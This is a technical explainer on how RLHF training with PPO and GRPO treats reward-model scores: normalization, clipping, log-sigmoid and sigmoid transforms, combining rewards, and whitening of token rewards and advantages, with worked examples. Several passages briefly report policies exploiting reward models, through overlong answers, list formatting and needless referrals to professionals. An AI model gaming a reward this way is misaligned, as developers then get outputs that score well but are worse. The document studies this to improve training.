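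With running statistics, the same response can get different rewards at different times. As the policy improves, $\bar r$ rises, so a response that was above average early in training may be below average later. The value function can adjust to this shift, but $\sigma(r)$ also changes, and the effective KL coefficient changes with it. If the standard deviation fell from 1.9 to 1.0 during a run with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05, the effective coefficient would fall from 0.095 to 0.05. Fixed statistics avoid this. *Dream2Reward* (2026), a method for training robots to handle objects, fixes them before policy learning, so the mapping from raw score to reward stays the same throughout.

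Clipping discards differences between responses beyond the same limit. Zheng and colleagues tested values of $\delta$ as low as 0.3. With the mean and standard deviation of the 6.9B summary scorer, a $\delta$ of 0.3 would put the limits at raw scores of 4.21 and 5.36, so summaries scoring 5.4 and 11.7 would earn the same reward. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 76% of them lie outside the limits, and the rewards for those responses show only whether they were above or below average. The limit of 5 or 10 in OpenAI's Baselines code would almost never affect normally distributed scores.

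A tight limit also caps how far the policy can drift under the KL penalty, whereas the raw score sets no such cap. With $\delta = 0.3$, the average reward can rise by at most 0.6. At $\beta = 0.05$ and with fixed statistics, this rise can offset the penalty for a KL divergence of at most 0.6/0.05 = 12.

Zheng and colleagues first tried scaling alone, dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum, and training collapsed just as it had without scaling. This makes sense if there is no KL penalty to balance against the rewards, because scaling preserves the relative differences between responses.

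Normalizing and clipping kept training stable for a time. But even at $\delta = 0.3$, the KL divergence and the other warning signs kept rising, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that longer training would probably end in the same collapse. Runs with different limits looked similar early on, but those with looser limits later changed the policy more and earned higher rewards, though their responses weren't necessarily better. Because the best limit was hard to identify, they recommend a loose one combined with other constraints. In their tests, only a penalty on KL divergence or a bonus for varied output kept training stable for long.

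### Bounded transforms of the score

Clipping counts a response's score fully up to the limit and ignores any excess. A curve that flattens gradually would still distinguish good responses from very good ones, but the difference would shrink as scores rise.

Wang and colleagues derive such a curve from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if people would prefer it to some reference response for the same prompt. The reward model's estimate of that probability is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score. The desired policy is the SFT model restricted to good responses, so it should multiply each response's original probability by the probability that the response is good, with an exponent to set the strength. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies by $\exp(u/\beta)$ for a reward $u$. The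 two agree if

$$u = \log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

This reward can't exceed 0, but it has no lower limit. When the score is far below the reference, the reward is nearly linear in the score, so improving a bad response still raises the reward substantially.

If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, then at $\beta = 1$ the raw score makes the optimal policy favor the second by a factor of 10, while the transformed score makes it do so by a factor of only 1.01. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factors are about $10^{20}$ and 1.2. Few people would notice the difference between these responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

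The log-sigmoid transform needs a sensible reference score for every prompt, because the raw score includes an arbitrary offset for each prompt that cancels under a linear transform but not under a nonlinear one. Wang and colleagues used the estimated 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores as the reference for helpfulness, and variations of "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. Without a reference, the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw score in their experiments.

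In their main experiment, they trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at many values of $\beta$. At every KL divergence from the SFT model, the transformed score gave higher win rates than the raw score, according to both a larger PaLM 2 model and a separate reward model. The policy also relied less on formatting answers as lists and on telling people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored too highly. Because the comparison is between policies at similar KL divergences, a hidden change in the strength of the KL penalty can't explain the result.

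*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the logarithm and uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, averaged over one or more reference responses. This method, Preference as Reward (PAR), keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The reward rises fastest when the response is about as good as the reference, as it is at the start of training.

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch and compared several treatments of the score. The table gives each policy's length-corrected win rate against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

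| Treatment of the score | Win rate against the SFT model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% |
| Normalizing by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% |
| Rescaling by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid with a reference (PAR) | 70.8% |

The first three policies had collapsed, and the two with running means wrote responses more than three times as long as the SFT model's. A limit set relative to the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which may be why clipping failed here. Fixed ceilings did reduce exploitation of the reward model in a separate test. The table doesn't include PPO-max's method, which normalizes and clips together.

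A weakness of the comparison is that all the runs appear to use the same $\beta$, 0.005, even though the effect of $\beta$ depends on the reward's scale. This value is a tenth of the one in the TL;DR work. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so near the reference PAR acts like a raw score with $\beta = 0.02$. For a response 3 points above the reference, the slope is 0.045 and the locally equivalent $\beta$ is 0.11. Fu and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 on the raw score lowered the reward and improved the win rate. Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty, which a search over $\beta$ for each method could have revealed.

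In further runs on a dataset of helpful dialogues, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with the raw score and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base, however, improved gradually with either reward. PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO, which Fu and colleagues suggest is because GRPO has no value function for extreme rewards to destabilize. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group, which undoes much of PAR's compression. PAR did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped.

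*RLPR* (2025) uses a related method to reward reasoning without a trained reward model. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after reasoning, minus the probability it assigns without reasoning, with the difference clipped to between 0 and 1. Reasoning that lowers the probability therefore gets 0, the same as reasoning that leaves it unchanged. The paper reports more stable training.

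### Combining several rewards

Scale matters even more when training adds up several scores, because the one with the widest spread has the most influence. A separate gain for each reward, measured beforehand, would equalize their influence, but a very high score on one could still make up for a low score on another.

The log-sigmoid transform does limit this. Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference for helpfulness and the same probability for harmlessness, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Their transformed scores add up to the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities. That product is 0.81 for the first response and 0.446 for the second, so at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. The product is the probability that a response is good in both respects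 if the two judgments are independent given the prompt and response. Wang and colleagues found that summing the transformed scores produced more responses above the SFT model's median on both measures than the best weighted sum of raw scores.

Work from 2026 concentrates on group-based methods. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. GRPO's normalized advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although a total of 2 means the second response succeeds at both tasks. GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2. It then normalizes the advantages over the whole batch to keep their size stable.

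*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts GDPO and gives another reason to use it. When two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum can have a very small spread, and dividing by that spread amplifies noise. *BalCapRL* (2026) objects to summing rewards before normalizing them because responses with the same weighted total then get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ. This is a defect only if the weighted total doesn't express what the developers want.

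In tool-calling tests averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation produced 0% correct formatting. In mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and one for staying under 4,000 tokens, GDPO beat GRPO on the AIME competition problems for all three models tested, but GRPO was slightly ahead on several other benchmarks. Both methods left the models less accurate on AIME than they were before this training, when they were free to write longer answers.

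Normalizing each reward also didn't determine which one the model would optimize. Staying within the length limit was easier than solving the math problems, and cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this change raised the model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its original 55.4%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

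## Whitening token rewards within each batch

Some PPO code rescales rewards a second time, after combining the score with the KL penalties. This step, called reward whitening, divides the token rewards by their standard deviation in the current batch but keeps their mean. The division is mostly harmless, but keeping the mean is a bigger problem because it adds the same constant to every token's reward, which changes a response's total reward in proportion to its length.

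### The whitening function

OpenAI's 2019 code whitens token rewards and advantages with the same short function. Huang and colleagues translated it into PyTorch in their 2023 post, where it has three steps:

1. `mean, var = torch.mean(values), torch.var(values, unbiased=False)` computes one mean and one variance over all the values passed in.
2. `whitened = (values - mean) * torch.rsqrt(var + 1e-8)` subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The function `rsqrt` returns 1 over the square root, so multiplying by it is a division. The tiny `1e-8` prevents a division by zero when all values are equal.
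3. `if not shift_mean: whitened += mean` adds the original mean back, but only if the caller has set `shift_mean` to False.

A reader's comment under the post suggests dividing by `rsqrt` instead, but that would multiply by the standard deviation and make a wide spread wider.

In the code, `shift_mean=False` restores the mean, but the 2023 post and the 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues both describe `shift_mean=True` as the option that does so. OpenAI's program passes `False` for token rewards and leaves the flag at `True` for advantages, so a programmer who followed the written explanation would swap the two settings.

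The `unbiased=False` setting is there because TensorFlow and PyTorch compute variance differently. The post demonstrates this on nine rewards, from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, with a mean of 1.6 and squared deviations that sum to 0.6. TensorFlow divides this sum by nine, for a variance of 0.0667. PyTorch by default divides by eight, the usual correction when estimating a variance from a sample, for a variance of 0.0750. After whitening with the mean restored, the rewards range from 0.051 to 3.149 in TensorFlow and from 0.139 to 3.061 in default PyTorch.

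The two standard deviations differ by 6% for nine numbers, but by about 0.002% for 512 summaries of 53 tokens each. The setting matters for reproducing an old program's results exactly, but not for training on batches of that size.

### How it differs from normalizing the score

Unlike normalization, whitening leaves the balance between the score and the KL penalty unchanged. Its standard deviation also measures something different. Normalization uses the spread between responses. Whitening uses the spread between tokens, most of which have a reward near 0 because the score sits on the last token alone. Without KL penalties, the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the token rewards are

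$$m = \frac{\text{average score}}{\text{average length}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\text{average squared score}}{\text{average length}} - m^2.$$

Suppose every response in a batch has 35 tokens, a plausible length for a TL;DR summary, and scores 1. Then $s$ is 0.167, and whitening multiplies the token rewards by 6. If the policy improves until every response scores 4, $s$ rises to 0.667 and the multiplier falls to 1.5. The multiplier depends on the average score as well as the spread of scores, and it changes from batch to batch as the policy learns.

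Whitening makes the value function harder to use after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2023) uses PPO's value function to guide a search over possible next tokens during text generation. The search adds a token's reward to the value predicted for the text that follows, so the two must be on the same scale. Normalization allows this because its constants are fixed before PPO starts and a developer can save them. With whitening, the value function's predictions are scaled by a factor that came from the training batches and is unknown at generation time.

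Liu and colleagues therefore switched off whitening when they trained GPT-2 Large to steer sentiment and reduce toxicity. Their sentiment model performed about as well as the earlier one they were copying, which suggests that whitening wasn't essential there. But they also switched off the adaptive KL coefficient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whitening.

### A constant for every token

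Whitening with the mean restored turns each token reward $r$ into

$$\frac{r-m}{s} + m \;=\; \frac{r}{s} + m\left(1-\frac1s\right).$$

The second term, $c$, is the same for every token in the batch. With a discount factor of 1, a response with $L$ tokens and total reward $G$ has a total whitened reward of $G/s + Lc$, which depends on its length.

For example, a batch might contain two responses, one with 3 tokens and one with 6, that both score 1 and have no KL penalty. The nine token rewards add up to 2, so $m = 2/9 = 0.222$. Their variance is $2/9 - 4/81 = 0.173$, so $s = 0.416$ and $1/s = 2.405$. The constant is $0.222 \times (1 - 2.405) = -0.312$. The table gives the results for this batch and for one in which both responses score −1.

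| | 3 tokens, score 1 | 6 tokens, score 1 | 3 tokens, score −1 | 6 tokens, score −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return before whitening | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Whitened reward, last token | 2.093 | 2.093 | −2.093 | −2.093 |
| Whitened reward, every other token | −0.312 | −0.312 | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Return after whitening | 1.47 | 0.53 | −1.47 | −0.53 |

Two equally good responses now have different returns. The shorter one has the higher return when both score 1, and the longer one does when both score −1. The returns in each batch still add up to 2 or −2 because whitening preserves the mean. Dividing by $s$ enlarges the total, and the constant offsets the excess by the same amount at every token, so the offset is larger for the longer response.

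The zero point of the score is arbitrary and normally doesn't affect which policy is best, but with whitening it does. Subtracting 2 from both scores in the example would reverse the preference for short responses.

Setting `shift_mean=True` would enlarge the length effect, because the function would subtract the mean without restoring it. The two responses that score 1 would then get returns of 0.80 and −0.80. Lambert says this zero-mean version improves stability more than confining rewards to the range from 0 to 1. That may be good advice for advantages, but for token rewards it would increase the gap between the two responses from 0.94 to 1.60.

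#### How large the effect is

It helps to express the constant in the units of the original score. The whitened reward equals

$$\frac1s\Big(r - m(1-s)\Big),$$

so apart from the overall scale, whitening charges each token $m(1-s)$. The charge is positive if the average token reward is positive and $s$ is below 1. It becomes a bonus if either condition fails, and a charge again if both fail. The next table assumes that all responses have about 35 tokens and the same score, with no KL penalty.

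| Score of every response | Mean $m$ | Standard deviation $s$ | Effect on each token, in units of the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | −0.086 | 0.50 | bonus of 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.17 | charge of 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.50 | charge of 0.043 |
| 6 | 0.171 | 1.00 | almost none |
| 9 | 0.257 | 1.50 | bonus of 0.128 |

At an average score of 3, adding ten tokens to a response is penalized as much as lowering its score by 0.43 points. This is a considerable penalty when $\beta$ is 0.05. If the per-token penalty stayed fixed and training reached its optimum, each extra token would make a response 0.42 times as likely, compared with a response that had the same score and the same probability under the SFT model.

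The sign can also change within a run. A policy whose first summaries score −3 would start with a length bonus, which would become a length penalty once the average score rose above 0. With KL penalties included, $m$ is the average of the score minus all the KL penalties, divided by the average length. Many programs log this average reward, so a developer who also logs $s$ can work out the sign.

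Long responses make the problem worse. Suppose a program gives correct answers to math problems a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. If 60% are correct and the average response has 1,000 tokens, $m$ is 0.0006, $s$ is 0.024, and whitening subtracts 0.000585 per token in the original units. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens then has a net reward of 1 − 1.17 = −0.17, which is lower than the −0.12 for a wrong answer of 200 tokens.

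#### Why it did no harm in 2019

In OpenAI's 2019 style tasks, every response had exactly 24 tokens because the program kept sampling until it reached that length, even if the model produced an EOS token earlier. The constant therefore added $24c$ to the total reward of every response. At each position, the sum of the remaining constants depended only on the position, so a value function can learn and subtract it.

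OpenAI's later summarization code truncated responses at the EOS token, so the policy could affect their length. Copying the whitening function into this setting introduces a length incentive that was absent from the earlier one.

### The argument that whitening is redundant

In *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO*, Jiacheng Liu argues that PPO needs neither operation, because other parts of the algorithm can reproduce their effects.

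1. Whitening replaces each token reward $r_t$ with $w r_t + b$. In the notation above, $w = 1/s$ and $b = c$.
2. Each return therefore changes from $G_t$ to $wG_t + b'_t$, where $b'_t$ is the sum of the constants from token $t$ to the end.
3. If the value function's predictions change in the same way, from $V_t$ to $wV_t + b'_t$, the constants cancel and the advantage becomes $wA_t$.
4. Advantage whitening divides by the standard deviation of the advantages, so $w$ drops out of the policy's loss.
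5. The value function's squared error grows by $w^2$, which a different value coefficient can offset.

For normalization, the argument adds one adjustment, multiplying $\beta$ by $w$ so that the KL penalty scales with the score. The bias is added only once per response, at the last token, so it raises every return by the same amount regardless of length, and the value function can learn to subtract it. This part of the argument holds when the gain and bias are fixed and all responses are scored in the same way.

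Whitening is harder to dismiss because of the third step. With a discount factor of 1, $b'_t$ is $c$ times the number of tokens from $t$ to the end of the response. Liu acknowledges in a footnote that $b'_t$ depends on position, but does not consider this a problem because the value function can learn to predict roughly how many tokens remain.

That would be enough if the text so far determined the remaining length. But the value function makes its prediction before the policy picks the next token, and one of the tokens it can pick ends the response. Let $n_t$ be the number of remaining tokens, including token $t$, and $\mathbb{E}[n_t]$ its expected value given the text so far. The best possible value function predicts $V_t/s + c\,\mathbb{E}[n_t]$. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is then

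$$\frac{A_t}{s} + c\,\big(n_t - \mathbb{E}[n_t]\big).$$

The extra term measures how much longer the response turned out than expected. A baseline may depend only on the text so far, but this term also depends on what the policy chooses next, so it can bias the gradient even though it averages 0 before the policy chooses a token. If $c$ is negative, the gradient raises the probability of choices that lead to shorter responses. A more accurate value function can't fix this, since the formula already assumes a perfect one.

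In the two-response example, suppose both responses answer the same prompt, share their first two tokens, and are equally likely. The short one ends at token 3 and the long one at token 6. Before reward whitening, both have a return of 1 and the value function predicts 1, so the advantages at token 3 are 0 and the update favors neither response. After reward whitening, the return from token 3 is 2.09 for stopping and 1.16 for continuing. The value function's best prediction is the average, 1.62, so the advantages are 0.47 for stopping and −0.47 for continuing. Advantage whitening cannot remove this difference, because it subtracts the same mean from every advantage in the batch and then rescales the results.

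Using a $\lambda$ below 1 doesn't avoid the problem. The value after the last token is zero, so choosing the EOS token changes the temporal-difference error at that token by $c(1 - \mathbb{E}[n_t])$. With a negative $c$, this is a bonus whenever $\mathbb{E}[n_t] > 1$, meaning the response was expected to continue past that token.

The argument assumes that each batch is large enough for its statistics to resemble the population's. With 512 responses and a standard deviation of 1.9, a batch's average score has a standard error of only 0.08, so the assumption is reasonable at any one point in training. But the population changes as the policy improves. In the earlier example with 35-token responses, the multiplier on the value loss would fall from 36 to 2.25 as the scores rose from 1 to 4, and a fixed value coefficient cannot reproduce that change. A clip range of 0.2 on the value function's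 predictions would also have to grow or shrink with $w$, because it is a distance in reward units.

So Liu is right that rescaling the token rewards adds little that other settings couldn't provide. But reproducing the per-token constant would require an explicit penalty or bonus for length. Switching whitening on can therefore change what the policy learns, but this isn't a reason to use it, because the reward model's arbitrary zero point sets the direction of the change.

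### What happened when Huang and colleagues switched it on

Huang and colleagues trained summarization models of each size with and without reward whitening. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar relative length, the models with and without whitening did about equally well. The chart for this comparison shows the 6.9-billion-parameter model with one random seed, so small differences in quality could have gone unnoticed.

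The lower preference rate doesn't necessarily mean that whitening made the summaries worse, because GPT-3.5's preference for the PPO summaries rose with length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) show in *A Long Way to Go* that length can strongly affect such results. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. When they replaced the reward model with a rule based only on length, the resulting policy beat the SFT model in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO.

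The per-token constant could explain why whitening shortened the summaries. Huang and colleagues don't propose this explanation, but it fits their setup, in which human summaries score 0 on average and PPO training raises the model's scores above that. As the table above showed, the constant penalizes length for 35-token summaries with average scores between 0 and about 6. It would also leave quality at a given length roughly unchanged, as they found.

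The fit doesn't prove the explanation. Scores above 6 would turn the penalty into a bonus, and individual summaries can score that high. A sample in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library, from a later 1-billion-parameter run, has a score of 6.84. But the explanation depends on batch averages, and the paper's text doesn't give the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards.

Whitening might also have shortened the summaries by making learning less effective. PPO tends to lengthen responses as it raises the reward, so a policy that has learned less usually writes shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues saw a similar effect when they normalized whole-response scores with a running mean and standard deviation, which adds no per-token constant. On WebGPT, the average answer shrank from 230 to 128 tokens and the average reward fell from 0.25 to −0.05. Tripling the KL coefficient gave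 almost the same result, with an average of 120 tokens and a reward of −0.06. Whitening doesn't strengthen the KL penalty, but it could slow learning by changing the scale of the value function's targets.

Training with token rewards divided by $s$, without subtracting or adding a mean, would distinguish between the two explanations. In the two-response example, both returns would then be 2.41. If the resulting summaries were as long as those trained without whitening, the constant would be the likely cause. If they were still short, the cause would have to be the rescaling.

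### Current defaults

Several libraries now leave token rewards unwhitened by default. In TRL, `whiten_rewards` defaults to False, according to Hugging Face's current documentation, *PPO Trainer*. TRL bases its trainer on the 2024 replication and keeps it in a module for experimental features. Hugging Face reports testing the trainer on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter model and the default `whiten_rewards` setting. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's, so PPO can improve summaries substantially on this task without reward whitening.

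The training toolkit Swift has the same option and default. Swift's *RLHF* page describes it only as normalizing rewards, which could lead a user to expect a fixed rescaling of the score. In verl, another open-source training library, the function for generalized advantage estimation uses the token rewards unchanged and whitens only the advantages it computes from them.

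## Whitening advantages across tokens

Most PPO code also standardizes the advantages before using them. The program takes all $N$ real tokens in a batch or minibatch, leaves out the padding, and replaces each advantage $\hat A_i$ with

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\hat A_i - m_A}{s_A + \epsilon},$$

where $m_A$ and $s_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ advantages and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Only the policy's loss uses the result. The program computes the value function's targets before this step, so the value function keeps learning on the original reward scale.

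### What the two operations do

Dividing by $s_A$ keeps the size of the policy's updates from depending on the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, the advantages also double once the value function has adjusted, and whitening cancels the factor of 2. Like reward whitening, advantage whitening doesn't change the balance between the score and the KL penalty.

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, already provides much of this protection. It divides each weight's update by a running average of that weight's past gradient sizes, so a constant factor on all advantages mostly cancels. But Adam's average takes many steps to adjust, whereas whitening rescales each batch immediately. The scale of the advantages also affects whether a cap on gradient size takes effect and, if the policy and value function share weights, the balance between their losses.

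The mean $m_A$ acts as a second baseline, cruder than the value function because it is the same for every token. Suppose the value function is 0.3 too low everywhere. The average advantage is then 0.3, and subtracting it removes the error. If the value function is 0.6 too low on easy prompts and correct on hard ones, with equally many tokens of each, the average is still 0.3. Subtracting it leaves an error of 0.3 on the easy prompts and creates an error of −0.3 on the hard ones.

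Whitening can amplify small errors and change the sign of an advantage. Advantages of 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.816, so whitening turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Advantages of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.00816, so they become the same three numbers. Whitening has multiplied the differences in the second batch by 122. If those differences were only errors in the value function, they now affect the policy update as much as real differences in quality would. The smallest advantage in each batch also becomes negative, so PPO would lower the probability of a token that turned out better than predicted.

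The change of sign does limited harm because the effects of subtracting a constant cancel on average. The subtraction pushes each token down in proportion to how often the policy samples it, and the proof that allows any baseline shows that these pushes sum to zero in expectation. They don't cancel exactly within one batch, so a badly placed mean adds noise. The change of sign also changes which end of the clip range applies to a token.

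Long responses have more influence on the mean and standard deviation, because both are computed over tokens. For example, a batch might contain a good response of 10 tokens, each with an advantage of 1, and a bad response of 90 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. The mean is then −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so whitening gives each token of the good response an advantage of 3 and each token of the bad one −0.33. If the good response were the long one, its tokens would get 0.33 each and the bad response's tokens would get −3.

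### Minibatch, batch and devices

The statistics are less precise than they would be if every token were an independent observation. All tokens in a response share one score, so their advantages are correlated, and the number of independent observations is closer to the number of responses. The rough errors below treat each response as a single observation from a normal distribution.

| Responses used | Typical error in the mean, in standard deviations | Typical error in the standard deviation |
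| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 0.04 | 3% |
| 64 | 0.13 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 35% |

The mean and variance used for whitening are fairly stable when computed over a whole batch of 512 responses. A minibatch of four gives poor estimates, which also change whenever the program reshuffles the data.

When training runs on several GPUs, each device usually holds only part of the batch, and a plain call to a whitening function uses only the tokens on that device. The sample can therefore shrink without anyone noticing. Suppose one device holds advantages of 1 and 3 and another holds −3 and −1. Whitening on each device separately gives −1 and 1 on both, so the advantage of 1 becomes −1 and the advantage of −1 becomes 1. Whitening all four values together, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.24, gives 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and −0.45, which preserves every sign.

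The devices can compute these numbers by exchanging only the count, the sum and the sum of squares of their advantages. Averaging the two devices' standard deviations gives 1 instead of 2.24. The error is largest when the devices receive different kinds of data, for example because the program sorts responses by length to reduce padding.

### Early evidence of a small effect

Zheng and colleagues report that Andrychowicz and colleagues found no significant improvement from advantage normalization. In their own tests, Zheng and colleagues normalized the advantages within each minibatch and then clipped them. A tight limit kept training stable for a time, much as clipping the rewards did, but a good limit was harder to find than it was for rewards. They argue that constraining advantages and constraining rewards should have similar effects in theory, so they recommend constraining the rewards.

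The recommendation is sensible, though the two operations aren't equivalent. With fixed statistics, a clipped reward depends only on the response, and the value function can learn to predict it, whereas a clipped advantage also depends on the rest of the minibatch. The tests combined normalization with clipping, so they don't isolate the effect of normalization.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face's TRL library whitens advantages in its PPO code and that the library's developers call this important. The paper's own algorithm trains the policy by predicting each token's value and has no whitening step. With 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, it achieved about as much reward as TRL's PPO on summarization and dialogue. Whitening is therefore not essential for learning these tasks, but the two algorithms differ in too many ways for this comparison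 to show whether PPO needs it.

### A test on problems the model can already solve

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested the operation more directly. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model, on 1,460 mathematical problems that it could already solve. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A good training recipe should reach nearly 100% accuracy on such a small set, so a failure would suggest a problem with the optimization rather than a weak model or a missing reward signal.

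Each run lasted 1,500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy generated 1,024 responses and trained on them once, in four minibatches of 256. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $10^{-5}$ for the value function. To detect overfitting, Qi and colleagues also measured accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

They started from the default PPO recipe in a June 2026 version of verl and changed one thing at a time:

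1. They replaced PPO's limit on the ratio with a limit on the change in the token's probability, a method called DPPO.
2. They kept the value function's predictions within the range of possible rewards.
3. They trained the value function on the final reward instead of on targets that include its own predictions.
4. They stopped whitening the advantages.
5. They showed the value function the reference answer, which the policy never saw.
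6. They made $\lambda$ depend on the response's length $L$, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.4L)$.

Each test kept the earlier changes, except that the sixth left out the reference answer. With PPO's original clipping, the reward rose and then collapsed. DPPO was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but not at 0.99, where the value function's errors enter the advantages. Qi and colleagues therefore used 0.99 to stress-test the next changes.

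Removing whitening left the training reward about the same but reduced overfitting on AIME. The raw advantages stayed within a small, stable range, while the range of the whitened advantages kept widening as the policy approached a perfect score.

A simplified calculation shows why the range grows. If all responses are equally long, $\lambda$ is 1, and the value function always predicts the current share of correct answers, $p$, then a correct response has an advantage of $1-p$, a wrong one has $-p$, and the standard deviation of the advantages is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

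| Share correct | Raw advantage, correct | Raw advantage, wrong | Whitened, correct | Whitened, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.33 | −3 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.10 | −9.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.03 | −31.6 |

Whitening makes the policy react more strongly to each mistake as mistakes become rarer. At 99.9% accuracy, about 36% of batches of 1,024 responses would contain no mistakes. The advantages in those batches would come entirely from value function errors, and whitening would scale them up to the same overall size as the advantages in a batch where half the answers were wrong. Without whitening, the gradient would nearly vanish, as it should when there is nothing left to learn. Adam would still partly offset this shrinkage, because it divides its updates by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which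 falls as the gradients shrink.

In this experiment, removing whitening reduced overfitting on a small dataset that the policy had almost completely learned. This supports a weaker claim than the one in Qi and colleagues' introduction, that whitening can destabilize training. The three earlier changes had already stabilized the run before they removed whitening, and removing it barely changed the training reward.

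The larger experiment used about 40,300 problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues added whitening back to a well-performing version of their recipe. The advantages again grew, though less than before, and omitting whitening brought only a modest gain. They suggest that training had not yet converged, which fits the calculation above, and still recommend raw advantages as the general default. Their tests on 30-billion-parameter models don't isolate the effect of whitening, because the baseline there differs from their recipe in two ways. It whitens the advantages and doesn't limit the value predictions.

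These tasks also had rewards with a known range, such as 0 to 1, so the raw advantages were already a sensible size. A reward model's scores have no natural scale, so someone who removes whitening from ordinary RLHF should first normalize the scores with a fixed gain. Otherwise, the size of the updates will depend on the scale of that reward model's scores. Another option is to keep whitening but use a much larger $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the advantages of 1, 2 and 3 from the first example would become −1.09, 0 and 1.09, but those of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would become only −0.09, 0 and 0.09.

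### Dividing by a group's standard deviation

The same question arises in group-based methods, but with much smaller samples. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. The table compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO for eight responses with rewards of 0 or 1.

| Correct answers in the group | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Dr. GRPO, correct | Dr. GRPO, wrong |
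| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

The division multiplies the advantages by 2 when half the answers are correct and by 3 when only one answer differs from the rest. This gives very easy and very hard prompts more influence, an effect critics call difficulty bias.

For large groups, GRPO divides the gradient of a prompt's success rate $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. GRPO therefore maximizes this quantity instead of $p$, and an improvement from 90% to 100% counts 3.2 times as much as one from 45% to 55%. This distorts the average success rate but also amplifies rare successes on hard problems, so whether it is a fault depends on the goal. Since GRPO normally puts the KL penalty in the loss, the division also weakens the penalty relative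 to the reward, by a factor of 3 on some prompts and 2 on others.

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make three objections to dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is computed from those same few rewards, which biases the estimate. It approaches zero when the rewards are similar, which they say makes the advantages explode. Dividing by it also rewards a response for being better than other responses to the same prompt instead of for being good in general.

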